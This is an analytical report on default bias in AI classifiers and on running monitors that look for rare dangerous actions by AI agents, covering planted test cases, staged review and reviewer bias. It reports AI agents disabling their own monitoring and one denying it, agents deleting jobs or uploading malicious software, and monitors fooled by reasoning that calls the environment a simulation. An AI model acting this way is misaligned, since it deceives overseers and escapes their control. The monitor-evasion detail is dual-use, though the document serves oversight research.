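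Contextual calibration failed mainly where part of the model's lean appeared only when it had a real text to label, so its answer to an empty input showed too little of the lean. Among the 38 most severe combinations, the method never worked when the lean on empty inputs was less than 55% of the average lean on real cases.

*Batch calibration* avoids this problem by subtracting the average log-odds over a batch of real cases. It restored a balanced mix of labels in all 45 combinations and accuracy in 36. But half the cases in these batches were positive. If only 2% were positive, the average would lie near the middle of the harmless cases' scores, so the method would flag roughly half of the harmless cases. It also needs a whole batch before it can be applied to any one case. Guo and Yuan treat it as a way to diagnose the bias, not to fix a system in use.

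Their experiment also suggests an even easier repair, which is to change the label words. When the labels were "positive" and "negative", Qwen3.5 answered "positive" for 88% of the film reviews. When the examples used "strong" and "weak" instead, it answered "strong" for 48%, and this pair worked for all five models. With "circle" and "square", all five answered "circle" every time. An owner can try several pairs of words on the same labelled cases and compare J for each pair.

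### Comparing answers with and without the evidence

*Contrastive decoding* runs the model twice, once normally and once with damaged evidence, such as an image covered in noise. It then exaggerates the difference between the two runs. At the usual strength, the rule for a yes-or-no question is

new log-odds of Yes = 2 × (log-odds with the image) − (log-odds with the damaged image)

Suppose a model that usually answers No is asked "Is there a dog?", and its log-odds for Yes are −1 with the image and −3 with noise. Doubling the first number and subtracting the second gives −2 + 3 = 1, so the answer changes to Yes. The idea is that the noisy run contains only the model's default, so subtracting it leaves the evidence from the image.

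If the noisy run gave −3 for every question, though, the rule would answer Yes whenever the log-odds with the image were above −1.5. This again amounts to lowering the threshold, but it requires a second run. The method can do better than a lower threshold only if the amount subtracted varies between questions in a way that helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether it does. They gave LLaVA-v1.5-7B a set of 9,000 questions, each asking whether an object was in a picture. The correct answer was Yes for half of them. They tried three versions of contrastive decoding and a much simpler rule that adds the same constant to the log-odds of every question. The rates in the table are calculated from the accuracy and the share of Yes answers.

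| Rule | Present objects reported | Absent objects reported | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.7% | 5.7% | 0.71 |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 83.2% | 13.2% | 0.70 |
| Contrast with a misleading instruction | 75.0% | 5.0% | 0.70 |
| Contrast with the least useful parts of the image | 80.2% | 8.4% | 0.72 |
| Best constant added to every question | – | – | 0.74 |

Developers use contrastive decoding to stop models from reporting objects that aren't there. But the version that uses a noisy image more than doubled these false reports. It made the model answer Yes more often, and the extra false reports slightly outweighed the extra objects it correctly reported.

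The best constant has a small unfair advantage because the researchers chose it on the same questions used to test it. But they also replaced each question's noisy-image adjustment with the average of those adjustments, which needs no such choice, and J rose from 0.70 to 0.73. Varying the adjustment from question to question had therefore made the answers worse.

One reason is that noise doesn't remove all the evidence. A probe could still partly predict from the noisy run whether the object was present, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.78, so the subtraction removes some of the evidence along with the default.

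This analysis covers one old model and one set of questions, and newer versions of the method may work better. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026), for example, builds its reference from the model's early layers and subtracts that reference when it conflicts with the image-based answer. An owner can test any such method against the best constant, chosen on separate cases. If the constant does as well, the second run wastes computing time.

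Instructions can move the default in the same way. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) added "Whenever possible, please select Yes" to the prompt and got improvements similar to those from contrastive decoding. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), a study of medical images with unusual anatomy, told models to expect an unusual finding unless the image clearly showed otherwise. The models had done worse on unusual anatomy, but with this instruction they did worse on normal anatomy instead.

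### When no threshold can help

Base-rate correction, contextual calibration and batch calibration each add a single constant to the log-odds of every case. This doesn't change how the cases rank, so J stays at zero if the score is unrelated to the truth.

In 9 of Guo and Yuan's 45 combinations, batch calibration made the models give both labels about equally often, but accuracy did not recover because the scores contained no information about the text. The balance of labels alone would have wrongly suggested that the calibration had worked.

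In such cases the owner has to change how the model arrives at its score.

### Describing before deciding

If a model encodes the evidence but doesn't use it, a different prompt may be enough to make the model use it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on photographs of skin diseases in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (September 2026). They mainly used MedGemma-4B, an open medical model that combines an image encoder with a language model.

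Researchers covered the lesion in 200 photographs and asked an AI model for a diagnosis. The model declined in only 12% of cases. In the other 88% it defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sometimes describing features that were not visible. When the researchers changed the prompt to make the model describe the lesion's location, type, border, colour and texture before choosing a diagnosis, it declined in 72% of cases.

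A model that had only become more reluctant to answer would also decline more often, so the right measure is again a difference, the share of covered lesions on which the model declines minus the share of visible lesions on which it declines. Wang and colleagues don't report the share for visible lesions, but they report accuracy on ordinary photographs, which rose in all five collections.

| Collection | Diagnosis only | Description first |
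|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 16.5% | 31.0% |
| eSkinHealth | 13.4% | 29.8% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 16.7% | 24.8% |
| SD-260, selected diseases | 24.3% | 33.8% |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 46.2% | 62.3% |

General reluctance can't produce more correct diagnoses, so the description must have helped the model use the photographs. On PAD-UFES-20, 62% of the answers were correct, so the model can't have declined more than 38% of the time. The gain varied between models. On Derm7pt, describing the photograph first raised one small medical model's accuracy from 20.9% to 38.5%, but InternVL3-4B's only from 5.7% to 6.2%.

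Wang and colleagues also found that the share of the model's attention going to the image while it wrote rose from 2.9% to 4.0% on Fitzpatrick17k. This fits the explanation that writing a description makes the model draw on the image, but attention to an image doesn't prove that the answer depends on it.

Adding a short description of each disease to the list of options also helped. On Fitzpatrick17k, the descriptions raised accuracy from 16.7% to 24.0%. In control tests, general dermatology text of the same length left accuracy at 16.7%, and descriptions attached to the wrong diseases lowered it to 12.7%. The gain therefore came from the content of the descriptions, not from the longer prompt.

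The longer prompts that increased false alarms from code reviewers and monitors asked for the verdict first, then for extra work if the model found a problem. The dermatology prompt asks for the same neutral description in every case, before the verdict. A monitor could similarly list what an AI system did before judging whether any of it was harmful. We can't tell from the skin photographs whether that would work, but we could find out by testing it on matched pairs.

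Even with the better prompt, MedGemma-4B uses only part of the information its image encoder captures. Matching the encoder's output directly to the disease names, without the language model, was on average 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the full model's direct diagnosis. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output with eight labelled images per disease scored 38.4% on Fitzpatrick17k. When the answer must come from a fixed list, bypassing the language model may work better than repairing it.

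### Training on similar images with different answers

Ordinary training for correct answers can strengthen a model's default if the wording of the questions often reveals the answers. The July 2026 paper *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* examines a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other researchers had trained further, using rewards for correct answers to about 23,000 questions about medical images. Its accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose slightly, from 56.5% to 58.8%, but its accuracy without any image rose from 34.5% to 54.8%, so it had mostly become better at guessing from the question.

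The paper's own version, CORAL, learned with an additional reward. The model answered each training question twice, once with the real image and once with a similar image that had a different correct answer, and received

reward = 1 if the answer to the real image is correct + 0.5 if the two answers differ

The training used 5,778 such pairs. A model that always gives the same answer never earns the extra half point, so training should discourage this. The researchers then tested the models on 400 questions under several conditions, including the real image, a grey rectangle, the same image cut into shuffled patches, no image, and a similar image with a different answer. The table shows results for four of these conditions and the share of answers that stayed the same after shuffling.

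| | Before training | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real image | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy, grey rectangle | 43.5% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy, shuffled image | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| Accuracy, no image | 34.5% | 50.8% |
| Same answer for real and shuffled image | 52% | 70% |

Accuracy with the real image rose by about 7 points, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 12.5. The share of questions that the model got wrong with the real image but right with the shuffled one fell from 14% to 6%. But CORAL also became less likely to change its answer when shuffling destroyed the image, the opposite of what the training was for. The gap between its accuracy with the real image and with no image shrank from 22 points to 12.5, so some of the improvement must have come from better guessing.

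Some of the test questions also came from the same benchmarks as the training pairs. The largest gain in accuracy, 15 points, was on one of those benchmarks. Accuracy on VQA-RAD, which supplied no training pairs, rose by 6 points, but that could be due to chance.

The reward may be part of the problem, because it is given for any change of answer, even from one wrong answer to another. On a yes-or-no question, a model that always says Yes gets an average reward of 0.5 if half the real answers are Yes, and one that answers at random gets 0.75, although J is zero for both. A reward of 1 for getting both images right and −1 for getting both wrong would give each model zero on average, because it is J calculated on pairs, as in the tests on code.

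Gurram's MedScope-4B is better evidence that paired training can work, because it was also tested on pairs. It detected when lesions had been erased far more reliably than the frontier models did.

Fine-tuning can also damage other skills. When Wang and colleagues trained MedGemma-4B on Fitzpatrick17k, its accuracy on that dataset rose from 16.7% to 47.3%, but its accuracy on open-ended questions about radiology images fell from 37.5% to 22.5%. So an owner should measure J on every kind of case the model handles, including kinds not in the new training data.

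### Correcting verdicts with a second model

If retraining the model is too expensive, a small classifier can learn when to reverse its verdicts. In January 2026, Bulgakov and Turchin built such a system for rare events. An open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters reads the notes on a case, reasons about them and gives a verdict. A simple classifier then uses the words in the notes and the reasoning to estimate whether the verdict is correct. If the classifier is confident enough that the verdict is wrong, the system reverses it.

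For each of three tasks, the classifier was trained on 80% of the cases and tested on the rest. The tasks were to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, which patients would have a cardiac arrest at least six hours later, and which complaints to financial companies would end in a payment. The false alarm rates and J in the table are calculated from the precision, catch rate and base rate.

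| Task | Base rate | Caught, before → after | False alarms, before → after | J, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to hospital | 22% | 16% → 45% | 10% → 23% | 0.06 → 0.22 |
| Cardiac arrest | 2.3% | 43% → 43% | 25% → 21% | 0.17 → 0.21 |
| Payment after a complaint | 21% | 39% → 39% | 24% → 24% | 0.15 → 0.15 |

The correction helped most with hospital returns, where the reasoning model had tended to answer "no return". The catch rate rose by 29 points and the false alarm rate by 13, so the model was doing more than predicting returns more often. Accuracy fell from 72.7% to 68.5%, so anyone judging the correction by accuracy would have rejected it. Predicting "no return" for everyone would have been the best choice by that measure, since it is right 78% of the time.

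For cardiac arrest, the system raised fewer false alarms but caught no more of the arrests. For complaints, even the best setting brought no improvement. Bulgakov and Turchin chose the best setting using the test cases, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new cases. The classifier also learned from labelled notes, so it may have learned signs of risk directly from them. A fair comparison would include a classifier trained on the notes alone.

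The cardiac arrest classifier was more than 90% confident in 1,053 of the 1,787 test cases. Those verdicts were 97.1% accurate but caught no arrests. Anyone who trusted them and sent only the other cases to a doctor would have automated the default answer of "no arrest".

Bulgakov and Turchin judge the system mainly by the money it would save, assuming that preventing an event costs 2% as much as the event and always works. The corrected system saves 43% of the cost of hospital returns, but by their formula, treating every patient as a likely return, without a model, would save 91%. For cardiac arrests, the corrected system saves 23%, while treating everyone would save about 13%. So at these assumed costs, the model is worth using only for cardiac arrests, the rarer event.

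## Running a monitor for rare dangerous cases

Dangerous cases may be thousands of times rarer in live traffic than in a test set, so even a monitor with a high J can be hard to run. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous, such as deleting another team's files. One monitor has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Another always outputs "no concerns".

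| Monitor | Dangerous actions flagged (of 10) | False alarms a day | Precision | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working monitor | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 99.9% | 0.80 |
| Always "no concerns" | 0 | 0 | no flags | 99.999% | 0 |

Before any flag, the odds that an action is dangerous are 1 to 99,999. A flag from the working monitor multiplies those odds by 800, so a flagged action still has less than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

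### Why accuracy and alarm counts favour the useless monitor

The working monitor makes about 1,002 errors a day and the constant one makes 10, so anyone who chooses by accuracy will choose the constant one. Compared with never raising an alarm, each catch removes an error and each false alarm adds one. The working monitor catches eight cases a day, so to be more accurate than the constant one it would have to raise fewer than eight false alarms a day, less than 1/125 of its current number.

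Choosing the threshold by the number of alarms has the same result, though it may take longer. At five minutes each, the 1,008 daily flags take 84 hours to review, and all but eight are false. Raising the threshold reduces the workload immediately. It also causes more misses, but the team can't count them, because nobody knows about a dangerous action the monitor cleared until it causes visible damage. Each increase therefore looks like an improvement, and the team keeps raising the threshold until the monitor flags nothing.

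A monitor's flag rate is useful only alongside the share of dangerous cases it catches, because a monitor that never flagged anything would have the lowest flag rate. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists the share of ordinary internal traffic that its monitors flag, with the note "lower is better". One monitor flagged 0.3%, and a newer version, which reasons before giving its verdict, flagged 1%. The older version does better on this measure, but it caught only 70% of the transcripts in which Mythos Preview had completed a hidden side task, compared with 93% for the newer one.

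The working monitor raises 125 false alarms for each dangerous case it catches. It is worth having if missing a dangerous case is more than 125 times as bad as a false alarm.

### What silence proves

The monitor would normally raise about 1,000 false alarms a day even if every agent behaved perfectly, so a day with no flags would almost certainly mean it was broken or disconnected.

A day without alarms is harder to interpret when few false alarms reach anyone. Suppose a filter removes every false alarm and keeps every correct one. If k dangerous actions occur in a day and the monitor has an independent 20% chance of missing each, the chance of no alarms that day is 0.2^k, which is 20% for one action, 4% for two and about one in ten million for ten. A day without alarms would then be strong evidence against ten dangerous actions, but much weaker evidence against one.

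This changes if the monitor reads only part of the traffic. If it reads a random 0.2% of actions, it has a 0.16% chance of flagging each dangerous one. It would then miss all ten on 98% of days, so a day without flags would be almost no evidence that no dangerous actions occurred.

A monitor may also be switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled Anthropic's safety classifiers on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people used the platforms in that time. The setting also disabled the logging of flags, so the empty log was no evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the stored transcripts, which gives some evidence of what the contractors did. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the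 company's own report, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts that did not come from deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them.

Agents can also interfere with the monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents weakened internal safety monitoring during their tasks, and that one then denied it.

### Planting known cases

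A company can find out whether silence means anything by putting known dangerous cases into the stream:

1. Collect cases of every kind of harm that matters, from past incidents where possible. Keep the list of planted cases away from the reviewers.
2. Insert the cases before the first automated check, in the same format as real traffic.
3. Record what happens to each one: whether the monitor flags it, whether later filters keep it, and whether a person escalates it.
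4. Plant a harmless twin of each case. If the monitor flags the twins as often, it is reacting to something other than the danger.
5. Tell the reviewers about each planted case after they have decided, and leave it out of the incident counts.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model, prompt or filters change.

If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n planted cases is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate that would make this chance 5%:

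(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If a monitor misses none of 30 planted cases, its miss rate could still be about 10%. Lowering that limit to about 1% takes 300 planted cases with no misses, which is a month of testing at ten cases a day. A much smaller test is enough to identify a bad monitor. One that always answers "no concerns" fails on the first case, and the working monitor, with its 20% miss rate, has a 0.1% chance of catching all 30 cases in a 30-case test.

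Anthropic ran a small test of this kind on the filter that sorts its monitor's flags. Its staff put five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the filter surfaced four. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 28% to 99.5%. Anthropic also changes the filter's rules regularly without measuring how the changes affect the catch rate, so even a larger test's results could soon be out of date.

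The 3/n bound holds only for cases like the planted ones. Three hundred rewordings of one incident are closer to one case than to 300. Planted cases can also be too easy. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the cases in which the agent openly states a harmful intention and 40% of the rest. If 90% of the planted cases contain such a statement but only 10% of the real ones do, the monitor will catch about 90% of the planted cases but only about 46% of the real ones. Reviewers who recognise a planted case may also treat it more carefully than a real one.

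Anthropic's results are consistent with this concern. Its newer monitor flagged all the synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only five of seven real internal transcripts that staff had collected as examples of recklessness or security risk. Seven transcripts are too few to establish a difference. On one benchmark, the monitor's catch rate also fell from 87% to 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless work came before the transcript. Short planted cases would therefore overstate the catch rate for agents that work for hours.

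Artificial cases can also be harder to detect. Another Anthropic monitor, which reads only the model's output, flagged 96% of conversations chosen for their stealth, but 72% of single invented passages of reasoning. It sometimes missed passages in which the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Planted cases should therefore match real ones in length, format and explicitness.

### Staged review

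Having a strong model read a million actions a day is expensive. A cheap, sensitive check can read everything first and pass on only the suspicious cases. Suppose the cheap check passes on 95% of the dangerous actions and 2% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that the strong model flags 84% of the dangerous actions it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. Multiplying the rates gives a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the same as the working monitor, but the strong model reads only about 20,000 actions a day instead of a million.

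Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, write the cost as

total cost = cost of the cheap check + f × cost of the strong check

where f is the share of harmless cases that the cheap check passes on. They leave out the harmful cases because these are a negligible share of real traffic. With their illustrative cost for the cheapest check, 0.1% of the strong model's, the two checks in the example would cost 2.1% as much as running the strong model on everything.

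The researchers tested staged review on prompts that seek information about biological weapons. The first check that needed the least compute was a probe on activations the guarded model already produces. It scores each token, keeps a running average, and reports the highest value that average reaches. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse, because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long text. With the best first checks, staged review used less than a tenth of the compute of the strong model alone, without a significant loss of performance. It sometimes did slightly better, probably because the first check removed cases that the strong model would have flagged wrongly. The models were from the Claude 3 family, so the figures are old, and the researchers did not test the method against people who deliberately targeted the first check.

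A serious weakness of staged review is that the strong model never receives the cases the first check clears, so the overall catch rate can't be higher than the first check's. Majhi and colleagues' system had this problem because its simple classifiers cleared many harmful prompts with high confidence.

In 2026, Anthropic found the same weakness in one of its own searches. After learning that models under evaluation might have attacked real computer systems, it had AI agents gather the transcripts in which a model could have had internet access. The agents gathered about 141,000, and a scan of these found three incidents. But the search had missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

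Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that a first scan had selected for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The known incidents served as planted cases, but finding all four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. The researchers also knew about the incidents when they designed the search, which made the test easier.

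A filter can also screen the monitor's flags. Anthropic's filter removes 95% of one monitor's flags. If such a filter removed 95% of the working monitor's flags but kept four-fifths of the correct ones, about 50 flags a day would remain, 6.4 of them correct. Precision would rise from 0.8% to 13%, but the catch rate would fall from 80% to 64%.

### Estimating how common violations are

Companies also want to know how many dangerous actions their agents take, but the number of flags is a poor guide. The working monitor flags 1,008 actions a day, about a hundred times the true number of dangerous ones. The number of false alarms varies by about 32 from day to day by chance, so if the number of dangerous actions doubled from 10 to 20, the eight extra flags would be too few to notice.

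Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest deals with this problem when it estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is p, and the labelling model has catch rate c and false alarm rate f, then

measured share = c × p + f × (1 − p)

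Rearranging this gives a correction:

p = (measured share − f) / (c − f)

The denominator is J, so no correction is possible when J is zero.

When violations are rare, false alarms distort the estimate of their share far more than misses do. If 0.1% of cases are violations, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of the other cases, the measured share is 0.19%, nearly double the true share. The misses alone would lower the estimate by only 10%. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their prompts to minimise false alarms, but require a minimum catch rate because otherwise the best prompt would be one that never finds a violation.

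The correction needs a very accurate value of f. With the correct values, the formula gives ten dangerous actions a day for the million actions. If the company believes f is 0.099% instead of 0.1%, the formula gives about 23, and at 0.101% it gives about minus three. Measuring f this precisely would take about 38 million labelled harmless actions.

Having people check the flags is easier. If they confirm eight a day, and the monitor catches 80% of planted cases, the estimate is 8/0.8, or ten real cases a day. This works only if the reviewers judge the flags correctly and the planted cases resemble the real ones.

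A company can also look for misses among the actions the monitor cleared. The working monitor leaves two dangerous actions among 999,000, so a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 2% chance of including one. Pinterest draws more of its sample from content with many views and a high risk score, then gives each item a weight that cancels out its higher chance of selection. Reviewers might read 500 of the 10,000 cleared actions with the highest scores and 500 of the other 989,000. A dangerous action in the high-scoring group would count as 20, and one in the other group as about 1,980. The estimated number of misses is unbiased even if the risk scores are useless, but then the method is no better than a simple random sample at finding misses. Every action needs some chance of selection, because the estimate would otherwise exclude misses among the actions that could not be selected.

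### The people who read the flags

Human reviewers can also favour the usual answer. Researchers have found that people searching X-rays or airport baggage miss more targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two experiments in which students judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. The students knew what share of the images in each block were cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. As the share rose, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

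Someone using Bayes' rule to be right as often as possible would also shift in this direction, so the students weren't necessarily paying less attention to the images. The shift is harmful if a miss is worse than a false alarm.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily reduce misses. If each of three people independently catches a cancerous cell with probability c, the majority catches it with probability c³ + 3c²(1 − c). If c is 48.9%, the majority catches it only 48.4% of the time. When the researchers took the majority of seven judgments per image, the miss rate at 10% prevalence rose slightly.

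Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users label medical images in contests for small prizes. Participants received no feedback on two-thirds of the images, and 20% of these were cancerous in every group. They received feedback on the other third, of which 20% or 50% were cancerous, depending on the group. Some participants answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

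When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When 50% were, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms, so the feedback mainly moved their threshold for calling a cell cancerous. The prizes may partly explain this, since contest scores depended on the feedback images, and leaning towards "no" helped people score points when only 20% of those images were cancerous.

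Combining probabilities worked better. With 20% in the feedback images, groups of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The averaged probabilities contained more information than a 50% threshold could use. In one example, after the researchers had adjusted each person's probabilities, about three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were in fact cancerous. The researchers corrected the averages with

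new log-odds = α × (old log-odds) + β

and chose α and β on the feedback images. The miss rate fell to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. J rose from about 0.7 to 0.88. Correcting only the individual answers made things worse, with individuals missing 58%.

Models trained on human labels can also reproduce these errors. Image classifiers trained on the groups' yes-or-no answers missed 24% of the cancerous cells, almost as many as the groups did.

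People who review the working monitor's flags see a much lower share of positives, 0.8%. Adding about 240 planted cases a day, with feedback to reviewers, would raise that share to 20%. The experiment's participants were not reviewing AI agents, so it is uncertain how much this would help. A filter that raises precision to 13% would also give reviewers a higher share of positives, and they would have fewer flags to read.

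In 2026, Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty tasks in the training of its models. Reviewers sometimes dismissed these correct flags as false positives, which left the tasks in training for longer, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It is unclear whether they did so because true flags were rare.

### What AI companies report about their own monitors

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In April 2026 its monitors covered most employees' use of its models at these rates:

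| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls that take actions, from the most common agent software | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02% |

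The output-only monitor flagged 1.2% of what it read, and the other monitor flagged 1%. At 1%, a million actions a day would produce 10,000 flags. After filtering, researchers read about 50 records of agents' work a week, so most flags never reached a person.

Anthropic also describes known misses. In two incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the later filter dropped them, probably because it targeted more serious kinds of risk. In a third case, described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, neither the logs nor the monitors covered an employee's agents. One of them deleted many jobs, and Anthropic found out only from the damage. According to the commentary, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic of which its monitors read 0.2%.

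When Anthropic tested newer monitors on its evaluation incidents, the ones that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour, but the ones that review the model's reasoning afterwards missed the case in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code repository. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Code reviewers have a similar weakness when they read a note that a safety check is present. Anthropic says that it had mostly reviewed only samples of its evaluations after they ended, and that it has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

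OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a long-running model failed during internal use in ways the company's evaluations had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. A monitor that judges each action separately is also more likely to raise a false alarm in a longer run. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per action, a harmless run of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

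Outsiders may notice an incident first. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, writes that OpenAI took a week to realise its models were behind a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, and realised this only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

### When a monitor flags too much

A monitor that flags too readily can be almost as useless as one that never flags anything. Suppose a third monitor catches all ten dangerous actions but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Its J is 0.95, higher than the working monitor's 0.80, but it raises 50,000 false alarms a day. If reviewers can read 1,000 flags a day, chosen at random, they will find a dangerous action about once every five days, compared with about eight a day using the working monitor. When dangerous actions are this rare, a small difference in false alarm rates can matter more than a large difference in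 J.

Language models can neglect base rates. Suppose one action in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor sees a sign that is 800 times as common in dangerous actions as in harmless ones. The correct probability of danger is about 0.8%, but a monitor that ignores the base rate would report 99.9%. A reviewer who believed that figure might shut down about 125 harmless agents for every dangerous one.

Most of the evidence for this tendency comes from older models. Besides the finding on GPT-4, *CogBias* cites a 2022 study in which step-by-step reasoning reduced errors in probability judgments without removing them. It also cites evidence that both people and language models neglect base rates less when they see counts instead of percentages. "Ten of every 1,000,000 actions are dangerous" may therefore work better in a monitor's prompt than "0.001% of actions are dangerous".

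Neither people nor models always make the error. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* builds on an experiment in which people judged whether a man or a woman who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor. The participants combined the base rate and the evidence accurately. Filbry and colleagues found that modern reasoning models that can run code come close to the exact answer.

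Making a monitor use the base rate correctly can stop it from flagging anything. If 1 case in 100,000 is dangerous and the monitor has to give the more probable answer, only evidence with a likelihood ratio above 99,999 would justify a flag. It is safer to ask the monitor for a score and set the threshold by how much harm a miss would do and how many flags people can read.

The company can then compare monitors by how many planted cases appear among the flags that reviewers have time to read. With 1,000 reviews a day, reviewers using the working monitor would see about 79% of the planted cases. With the monitor that raises 50,000 false alarms, they would see about 2% if they chose flags at random, and more if its scores put the dangerous actions near the top. With the monitor that always answers "no concerns", they would see none.
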